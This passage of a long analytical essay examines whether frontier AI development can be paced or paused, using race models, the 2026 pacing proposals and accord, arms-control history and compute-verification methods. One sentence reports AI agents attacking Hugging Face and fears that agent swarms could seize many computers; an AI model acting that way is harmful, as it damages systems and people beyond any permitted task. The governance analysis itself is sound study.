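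Barnett works for an institute that wants dangerous AI development to stop, and his argument is open to misuse. The absence of a visible point of no return is a reason for care, but it doesn't show that the point is near. People could have made the same argument ten years ago, when it would have been premature. His evidence that the window is closing now is that developers keep publishing better ways to train models across scattered clusters, and that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, though most chips are still in American data centres. These trends are good evidence for keeping track of chips, but much weaker evidence on whether governments should go on to use the option they had preserved.

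### Giving up a technology that people already use

Resistance to AI grows along with dependence on it, especially where people can see what the industry is building. Data Center Watch, a project that follows such disputes, counted $98 billion in American data centre projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. Residents mostly complain about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland, so their support for a limit doesn't depend on what they think about extinction.

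Local opposition is more likely to move a data centre than to stop it. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project, and the developer pursued plans to build outside the city's jurisdiction. Such delays can raise costs and slow the industry, but a company that can choose among thousands of towns needs approval from only a few.

Societies have also abandoned technologies that almost everyone used. Drivers had used leaded petrol for about half a century when American regulators began to phase it out in the 1970s. From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters, which lead would have ruined, so leaded petrol became less useful with each new car. In Arthur's model, this counts as a successful large intervention. Even so, Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021.

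Facebook's face recognition system is a closer parallel because it is itself AI. In November 2021 the company shut down the system, which recognised faces in users' photos, and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. Over a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in. The company could drop the system easily because people still had their photos and could tag their friends by hand. Three years later Facebook's parent company, Meta, began testing face recognition again, this time to catch advertisers who use celebrities' faces in scams.

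Drivers who gave up leaded petrol kept their cars, and Facebook users kept their photos. A limit on frontier models would likewise let people keep today's AI. A ban on all AI would leave them without a substitute, and the longer they organise their work around AI, the more a ban would harm them. But a company content with today's models may still want the next one if it expects a competitor to get it.

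## Competition between companies and between states

A company that would be content with today's models may still build a better one because it expects a rival to do so. The rival may be reasoning the same way, and so may the two companies' governments. Researchers have modelled such races to work out how much safety the racers give up and when a racer would do better to stop.

### How much safety a racer gives up

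The best-known of these models comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, which depends on luck, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70 percent chance of avoiding a disaster for everyone.

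Suppose the teams in a race know one another's skill, and each gets 1 for winning safely and nothing otherwise. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, which is the probability that its win would be safe, and the highest score wins. The leader has a skill of 1.5 and its closest rival 1.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 1.0, and the rival can beat it with a safety level just under 0.2. The rival would do so, because an almost one-in-five chance of a safe win is better than losing. The leader therefore cuts its safety level to 0.3 and scores 1.2. The rival could match that only by dropping safety altogether, and it would gain nothing because its win would be certain to end in disaster. The leader's safety level therefore equals its lead in skill, and the risk of disaster is 70 percent.

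Less hostile rivals take fewer risks. If the rival valued a safe loss half as much as a safe win, the leader could raise its safety to 0.6. The rival could still win by cutting its own safety to 0.3, but it would do just as well by letting the leader win.

The table gives the chance of disaster for different numbers of teams, again assuming that losers get nothing. Each team's skill is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2.

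| Number of teams | No team knows any skill level, even its own | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all skill levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win and so gains less from making its own AI safe. Knowledge of other teams' skill raises the risk because it lets teams see when a race is close. Two teams that know nothing about either team's skill both choose full safety. If they could see each other's skill, a team with a narrow lead would have to cut corners on safety, and a team with a large lead couldn't be any safer than it already was.

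Controlling AI through openness is awkward because an inspector who checks whether a company is keeping its promises also learns how good its models are. But the inspector can tell rivals that the company is keeping its promises without telling them how far ahead it is. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report had a similar aim.

Having more developers also makes it more likely that one of them will misjudge the danger, even if none is trying to beat the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls this the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious developer decides for everyone. Suppose an AI is too dangerous to launch, and each developer has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it safe. With five developers who judge independently, the chance that at least one launches it is 41 percent.

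### When a state should stop for its own sake

In the Armstrong model, a team's payoff from a disaster is zero, which is no worse than its payoff from losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues ask what happens when a disaster is much worse than any defeat. The following case simplifies their problem and uses different rules from their model.

Suppose two states can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both. Each state that races adds an independent 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both race or both pause, they have equal chances of winning. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe.

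Suppose first that the rival pauses. A state that also pauses has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. If it races instead, it gets 1 with a probability of 0.85 and −*C* with a probability of 0.15. Racing is better as long as

0.85 − 0.15*C* > 0.5,

which means that *C* is below 0.35/0.15, or about 2.33.

Now suppose the rival races. A state that pauses is certain to lose and still faces the rival's 15 percent risk, so it gets −0.15*C*. If both race, they avoid catastrophe with a probability of 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.7225. Each then wins half the time, which is worth 0.361, and they face a 27.75 percent risk of catastrophe. Racing is better as long as

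0.361 − 0.2775*C* > −0.15*C*,

which means that *C* is below 0.361/0.1275, or about 2.83.

| *C* | Both pause | One races alone | Its rival, which pauses | Both race | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.08 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.38 | −0.33 | Trust game |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.60 | −0.75 | Pausing is always best |

Below 2.33, each state should race whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. Between 2.33 and 2.83, each should do what it expects the other to do. Above 2.83, a state should pause even if its rival races, because the added danger of joining in would outweigh the chance of victory.

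A state with a *C* of 2.33 would accept up to a 30 percent risk of catastrophe to turn a certain but safe defeat into a probable victory. That is reckless if catastrophe means extinction, so a government that believed in the 15 percent risk would probably have reason to pause. But if each racer added only a 5 percent risk, racing would be best up to a *C* of 9. Two governments that fear extinction equally could still disagree about racing because they differ on how likely it is to cause extinction.

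### Four strategic worlds

The full model has four variables. The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state leads the other. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where a safe loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. *C* again measures how bad a catastrophe would be. The last variable, *σ* (sigma), is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and a high value makes the weaker state more likely to win by luck. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with a probability of

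1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/*σ*)).

If one state races while the other pauses, the gap shifts by 0.15 in favour of the state that races. With *σ* at 0.1, this raises that state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent if the two were level, and from 27 to 62 percent if it trailed by 0.1.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations, which they call worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the weaker state races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The table shows which values of *C* produce each world, using their formulas with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1.

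| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | none | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

The weaker state is usually harder to persuade to pause. At a gap of 0.1, the leader would join a mutual pause once *C* reached 0.4, but its rival would not join until *C* reached 2.8. A small lead can make agreement harder than no lead because a pause takes away the weaker state's best chance of catching up.

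Between equals, Trust covers a much wider range than in the simplified case, where it ran only from 2.33 to 2.83. In the full model, only the winner's safety matters, so a state that joins a race doesn't add its own risk to its rival's and has less reason to hold back alone. The better assumption depends on whether a losing project can still cause a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a loser might go on to build its own superintelligence, which would make pausing alone more attractive than their formulas suggest.

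A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If the prize *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, a mutual pause between equal rivals becomes stable at a *C* of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 has almost the same effect, because racing then leads less reliably to victory.

The model favors pausing in one respect, because it assumes that a pause removes all the risk and that one of the states still builds superintelligence in the end. A real pause would probably leave some danger. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker who chooses once. As Roussel and colleagues note, an American president has to win elections every four years, so a policy that serves the country can still hurt the party in power.

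They argue that governments see *C* as higher than before, so a moratorium may be closer than most people think. Their evidence is mainly experts' warnings, polls, a 2023 American executive order and several governments' new safety institutes. These suggest that governments take AI risk more seriously than they did. But founding an institute costs a government very little, so it is weak evidence that the government would give up a lead.

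### Whether competition selects the adopters

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that economic and military competition between societies spreads powerful technologies in the long run, regardless of how any government reasons about them. He grants that people have many choices about how to use a technology, but societies that reject a powerful one tend to become poorer and weaker than those that adopt it. In time they copy the adopters, depend on them or fall under their control. Most of the surviving societies will then use the technology, even if few people in any of them wanted it.

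The industrial revolution fits this pattern. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) recounts that output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890 but rose by only 7 percent in Russia, which industrialised late. In 1790 China had about a third of the world's manufacturing, and Europe and India had about a quarter each. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, China 6 percent and India less than 2 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land.

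AI could produce such differences faster. In one of Jones's examples, AI raises yearly growth from 2 percent to 10 percent. If two equally rich countries grew at those rates, the faster one would be nearly ten times as rich after 30 years. The slower country might then be unable to defend itself or influence the rules, even if it had been right about every danger.

However, selection works only if the adopters survive. A technology that makes a country rich for 20 years and then destroys it would look like a success until the end. If it destroyed everyone, no careful society would be left to take the adopters' place. Dafoe's argument therefore helps explain why dangerous technologies spread, but it is no reason to expect that the spread will turn out well.

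Competition also takes time to select winners and leaves countries some choice. Europe's advantage in 1900 came from more than a century of building factories, railways and schools. A country that waited a year for each new AI model but then used it widely might grow faster than one that built the best model and hardly used it. Scharre expects AI's largest long-term advantages to come from civilian uses that raise productivity and improve health. If so, competition gives countries a strong reason to adopt AI but less reason to be the first to build each model.

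Competition between companies could in principle favor caution. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a safety practice and attracts talented people who value it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason, and he says those companies then usually take an interest in it. This can spread practices that are a small burden compared with the benefit of hiring a good researcher. It is less likely to persuade a company to give up its lead, because a rival that didn't do the same would gain an advantage worth far more than a few recruits.

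### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Scharre thinks "arms race" describes the competition poorly, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and most of its uses have nothing to do with weapons. He also applies a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who reserved the term for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast, by more than 10 percent a year instead of the usual 4 or 5. In 2020 the US Department of Defense spent about $5 billion, or 0.7 percent of its budget, on AI research and development.

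AI spending has grown enormously since then. Investment in the American economy is projected to reach roughly $800 billion in 2027, more than the whole defence budget in 2020. But most of this money comes from companies that hope to sell AI to businesses and consumers, which supports Scharre's point that the race is not mainly about arms. It still fits the models of a race described above, because each company spends partly out of fear that another will get ahead.

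Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", which means that a state's efforts to protect itself make other states less secure. For example, if one army lets machines make decisions faster than people can, its enemies may feel forced to do the same, and both then have less control over a war. He also warns that believing they are in a race can lead armies to skip tests. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. No rival was about to build the same aircraft, but its developers were under pressure to keep to a schedule and carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. In April 2000 that problem caused a crash that killed 19 people.

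Others question whether China is racing towards superintelligence at all. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there before the United States. They quote the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have almost entirely constructed the story of such a race. They also point out that the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in an all-out race.

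In 2025 the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan doesn't prove that the Chinese government shares its goal, but American officials can hardly ignore it. Rendall and colleagues warn that if the United States responds by racing, China may feel compelled to join in.

### Whether anyone can win

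The case for racing also depends on the winner gaining a large and lasting advantage. A superintelligent system might find an enemy's submarines or disable its nuclear missiles, in which case a government could regard losing the race as surrender. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome. Other researchers expect spies to steal any breakthrough before its owner can make much use of it.

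Doubts about the prize have a large effect in the simplified case. Suppose losing safely is worth 0.5 instead of 0, because the loser soon gets the same technology. If the rival pauses, pausing is now worth 0.75, so racing is better only if 0.85 − 0.15*C* is above 0.75, which requires *C* to be below 0.67. If the rival races, *C* must be below 0.92. A government that expected to catch up after losing would therefore be deterred from racing by a much milder catastrophe than one that feared permanent defeat.

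Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the possibility of a decisive advantage to argue for safety. In June 2024 he urged the United States to build a large lead so that it could give up part of that lead to make superintelligence safe. The Armstrong model partly supports his argument, since the leader in that model can take safety precautions up to the size of its lead. But a government has to be willing to give up some of its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would. They also object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would let itself fall hopelessly behind without starting a war to prevent it.

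### How close the rivals are

No company has a long lead. The record on Epoch AI's index passed between several American companies in the year to March 2026, and new records often beat the old ones by less than the margin of error. China is not far behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. The paper concludes that giving up safety rules for a lead that disappears within months makes no sense for a country.

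Those figures come from a 2025 report and may exaggerate the change. When the best models approach a perfect score on a test, weaker models' scores catch up even if the leaders are still much better at harder work. Measuring the gap in time partly avoids this problem. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December 2026, Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the leaders' true advantage is probably larger.

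A lead of three to seven months limits what one company can achieve by slowing down. Amodei hopes a slowdown could give researchers an extra year or two to make AI safe. If the leader stopped alone for that long, several rivals would probably overtake it, and the world would gain little time. The followers might slow down a little too, because some of them train their models on answers from the leader's models. But they also do their own research, and each would have a strong reason to take the lead once it could.

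Open-weight models make competition harder to control. If the leading companies agreed to stop at a certain capability, an open-weight developer might reach it a few months later and publish a model that nobody could withdraw. The agreement would therefore have to include the next group of developers within months.

### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The letter warned that laboratories had an incentive to cut corners on safety to release products sooner.

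No leading developer agreed to the pause. In July 2023, less than four months after the letter appeared, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. He may have wanted a pause but preferred to compete if there wasn't one. Players in a trust game make the same choice when they don't expect others to hold back. However, someone who had signed the letter only to slow his rivals would also have started a company.

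Governments responded by holding summits and setting up institutes. In November 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which expressed concern about catastrophic risks from frontier AI but set no limit on training.

Amodei still thinks a pause would have been premature in 2023. He says that studying the models of that time to learn about the dangers of later ones was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

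### The call for pacing in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons why he had changed his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

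Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same lasting access that employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that companies would need their governments' help with the second step because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

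Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to outside evaluators as well, Musk wrote "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details still needed work. None of them promised to slow down alone.

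Connor Martin of the Council says the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. But in a true prisoner's dilemma, assurance would not help, because each company would race even if it knew the other would slow down. If the companies want only assurance, they are in a trust game, and outside evaluators could solve much of the problem. The companies' statements don't show which game they are in, because a company that planned to race regardless would also say it was willing to slow down if others did.

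Investors did not welcome the idea of a slowdown, and AI shares fell that week. The companies had already made commitments that a slowdown would make harder to pay for. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Even so, investors had not lost faith in the industry. By the end of September, Anthropic was planning a share sale that could value it at more than $2 trillion, though its draft prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) adds that OpenAI had delayed its own listing but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

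### What the governments did

President Trump rejected a slowdown within two days. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he told reporters that the United States was leading China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". In the race model, this corresponds to a winner's advantage close to 1. Someone who believes him and thinks a catastrophe unlikely should race regardless of what China does.

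China also objected, for a different reason. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and the world in grave danger. Beijing called the appeal fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman said confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt efforts to govern AI worldwide. The spokesman was criticising how Amodei had presented the plan, and we can't tell from his remarks whether China would accept a limit that applied equally to both countries.

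The American government could solve the companies' problem within the United States without China's help, because a law can bind all the companies there, much as financial regulators stop all trading when prices move too fast. No authority can bind two rival states in this way. Trump's argument links the two races, because he won't restrain American companies while Chinese ones are free to continue.

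On 29 September, Trump settled for a promise from six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and agreed on four layers of control.

| Layer | Who carries it out | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | The company | Monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons |
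| Internal checks | A separate team in the company | Makes sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
| Outside audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Judges whether the controls work |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems |

The accord gives companies a shared standard, and an independent auditor may find faults that staff have missed or ignored. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, and the company's own directors, not the auditor, have to make sure that it fixes a problem. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The accord supplies some of the agreement and detection that a control regime needs, but not the other two requirements, a clearly defined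 act to limit and a penalty. It also leaves out every Chinese developer.

Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, seemed to treat the matter as settled, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The same day, OpenAI presented products meant to let AI act more independently, including a new personal assistant. Companies could speed up AI development without breaking any promise in the accord.

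The White House had also dealt with China directly. President Xi made a state visit in September, and Amodei praised the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep each government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, and officials who use it might learn to trust each other, but it doesn't require either government to limit its AI development. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down wider cooperation despite the progress at the summit.

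### What the companies delayed

By early December, the call for pacing had led to more inspection than delay. Anthropic's outside evaluators had begun work, and the company had made two short delays, a six-week postponement of pretraining and a 14-day wait. OpenAI's most prominent delay was to its stock market listing and did not stop any training.

This is roughly what the race models predict when competitors cannot hold each other to commitments. Each company took steps that would put it at little disadvantage if the others did nothing. Anthropic went further than the rest, but such short delays hardly threaten its position. Amodei then proposed a legal speed limit in November, which suggests that he no longer expected voluntary steps to be enough.

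The test was short, though, because less than three months passed between his essay and early December, and governments seldom pass a major law that quickly. The companies' agreement may still matter if Congress takes up the subject, because lawmakers will find it easier to regulate an industry whose leaders have already said publicly that it is moving too fast.

### Whom a slowdown would favour

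Some critics think the call for pacing mainly served the companies that made it. Karpf observed that the company asking everyone to slow down was ahead. John Strand, a security specialist quoted by TechRadar, said that until that weekend he had leaned towards seeing such calls as "purely performative". Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, the use of regulation to protect an established company from competition. He also promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

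Slowing every company equally helps the leader in one way. If the leader is six months ahead and a law halves everyone's pace, the follower needs twelve months to reach the leader's present level, so the leader can sell the better product for twice as long. Audits and outside evaluators also cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost a large one.

A slowdown that binds only the leading developers helps their followers catch up. If a leader with a six-month lead halves its pace for six months while the follower continues at full speed, the leader makes three months' worth of progress and the follower makes six, so the lead shrinks to three months' worth of progress. Anthropic's voluntary steps are of this kind, as are rules that apply only above a high level of capability, until the followers reach that level too. Whether pacing protects incumbents therefore depends on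 whom a rule covers and how much it burdens them, and a legislature can decide both.

Amodei's promise to preserve the leaders' advantage is a fair reason for suspicion, but the leaders would be unlikely to support a plan that threatened their position. The difficulty is getting everyone else to accept the plan too. Amodei wants the United States to seek agreement with China while keeping its limits on the sale of advanced chips. To Beijing, that can look like a proposal to slow the race while America is ahead and China is short of chips. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the trailing state has to fear catastrophe more than the leader before it will agree to pause, and terms that fix it in second place give it even less reason to agree.

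## Technologies that were restrained and technologies that were not

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles despite their bitter rivalry, and biologists once postponed experiments they badly wanted to do. If AI is hard to control because lines are blurred, benefits are large, agreement is weak and breaches are hidden, then earlier restraint should have succeeded where the opposite conditions held. Most cases fit that prediction, but nuclear weapons, the most important case, fit it badly.

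### What makes a weapon controllable

Lamberth and Scharre argue that whether states limit a weapon depends on whether they want a limit and could keep one. States want a limit when a weapon seems horrible and isn't much use. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, yet nine states keep them because no other weapon has the same political power, while almost every state has renounced gas. Arms control therefore succeeds most often with weapons of little value, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to limit AI.

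A limit holds only if the rule is clear, there are few enough parties, they have some way to check compliance, and their armed forces are able to obey. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany bombed only military targets in each other's territory. Then in August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the Blitz followed. A limit on what AI models can do would be similarly fragile, because a developer could break it by accident if a model turned out more capable than planned.

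Rules also fail when they rest on wrong guesses about the technology. Before the First World War, states had outlawed gas only in projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres without technically breaking the ban. Maritime law required submarines to surface and give warning before they sank a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply at first, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship.

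A bright line helps, but states can sometimes restrain a technology without one. The American and Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules about what each side could build. It helped that only two parties had to agree, and that the rules limited building weapons in peacetime, not using them in war. It may also be easier to ban a weapon before armies rely on it, as states did with blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. Negotiators who act that early know little about what they are banning, as Collingridge would have expected. In 1899 states banned expanding bullets in war, but police forces now use them widely because they are less likely to pass through one person and hit another.

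### Telling military from civilian uses

*Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 paper by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, sorts 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to come close to catch a violation, and if the technology is widely used, they also see many other secrets.

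The 24 technologies produce 29 cases because some of them changed over time. The table shows how many cases led to some kind of agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | 2 of 2, such as long-range missiles after 1970 | 16 of 16, such as warships (victors imposed 3 of these on defeated countries) |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | 3 of 6, such as nuclear technology | 1 of 5, biological weapons after 1953 (the others include cyber weapons and recent drones) |

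Long-range missiles became easier to control over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on them and asked for inspections, because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. American intelligence could tell them apart from a distance, so the United States dropped its demand for inspections and the two countries reached an agreement.

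Space technology proved harder to restrain. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and by the 1980s armies and businesses depended on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of the table the "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall there. An AI system's purpose is hidden in its software, and the same software is used throughout both armies and economies. The think tank NIPP (2026) also considers it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and limit.

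The evidence for the dead zone is weaker than it looks in the table. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity. AI as a whole resembles electricity more than it resembles a missile, so their data contain no close precedent for AI. They also gave chemical weapons and modern biological weapons the same scores (hard to recognise, few military uses, many civilian ones) but put chemical weapons in the bottom left corner and biological weapons in the dead zone. States inspect chemical plants but have never managed to inspect biological ones, and knowing this may have influenced where Vaynman and Volpe placed the two.

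Two years later, Vaynman and Volpe proposed an "AI cartel" in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Its members, leading states and companies, would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to keep their access to government customers. The cartel would create a clear line between military and civilian AI, which the technology itself doesn't provide, but it wouldn't limit a dangerous civilian model.

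### When inspection exposes too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is the risk that inspectors will learn how to attack what they inspect. A deal has to reveal enough to detect cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would gain by breaking the deal and using what it learned.

The following numbers simplify their model. A country has promised not to arm but could start a secret programme. In any year the programme would cost 1 and have a one in ten chance of producing a weapon worth 60, so a year of cheating is worth 5 on average. The deal creates a benefit of 10 for the two countries to share. The cheat loses its share if inspectors discover the programme, or if the programme succeeds and the weapon becomes known. If *p* is the chance that inspectors discover an unfinished programme, the country stays honest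 as long as

(0.1 + 0.9*p*) × its share ≥ 5.

| Chance of discovery (*p*) | Share the inspected country needs | What remains for the inspecting country |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13.5 | nothing, so no deal is possible |
| 60% | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Suppose spies and satellites alone give a 30 percent chance of discovery. The countries then need inspections. If inspections raise the chance to 60 percent, the deal survives only if the military secrets that inspectors pick up are worth less than 2.2 to their own government. More thorough inspections raise that limit, but they also reveal more secrets.

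Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three different periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared exposing its military weaknesses, while France refused to trust Germany without them. The most successful limits covered only the largest warships, which spies could count. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though, by Coe and Vaynman's account, it had nothing to hide. It feared that the United States would use the information to overthrow it.

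Governments must also decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, no scientist could derive either number from that fact. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

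### Checking AI chips and data centres

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that outside experts can confirm, and that no comparable measurement yet predicts what harm an AI system might do. Limits on computing power partly avoid this problem, because the chips that train a frontier model are physical objects and use large amounts of electricity. A United Nations brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), gives these properties as a main reason to focus on chips.

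Data centres still pose the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. The same chips may serve customers, scientists and spies. An inspector checking how a country uses them could also learn how quickly it can mobilise computing power, which sites are used for intelligence work and how a company trains its best model. Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying makes a government restrict access, which leaves doubts. Opponents of the agreement then use those doubts to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying.

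Engineers hope to break this circle with devices that confirm compliance and reveal little else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six kinds of check that a government could combine:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
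- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work.

The last three could begin with little preparation. The first three need much more research before they could stop a determined state from cheating. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Simpler checks could come sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that could be used within about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what.

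Finding the data centres that a state doesn't declare is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can mostly find sites with at least 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, because such sites need about 10 megawatts of electricity and unusually large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The 10,000 figure rests on a single study of sites that nobody was trying to hide. A state that tried could perhaps hide a larger site, while intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

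Whether that is good enough depends on where states set the limit on training compute. Four of the proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap it at a fixed amount, one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach each limit if its chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed.

| Hidden H100 chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
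|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

Satellites could help enforce a limit of 10²⁷ computing operations, since any site small enough to escape detection would take at least eight years to exceed it. That would not work for a limit of 10²⁴, which 1,000 chips could reach in a month. As algorithms improved, states would have to lower the limit from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ to keep restricting the same capabilities. This would take three years if efficiency rose tenfold a year, or a little over six if it rose threefold.

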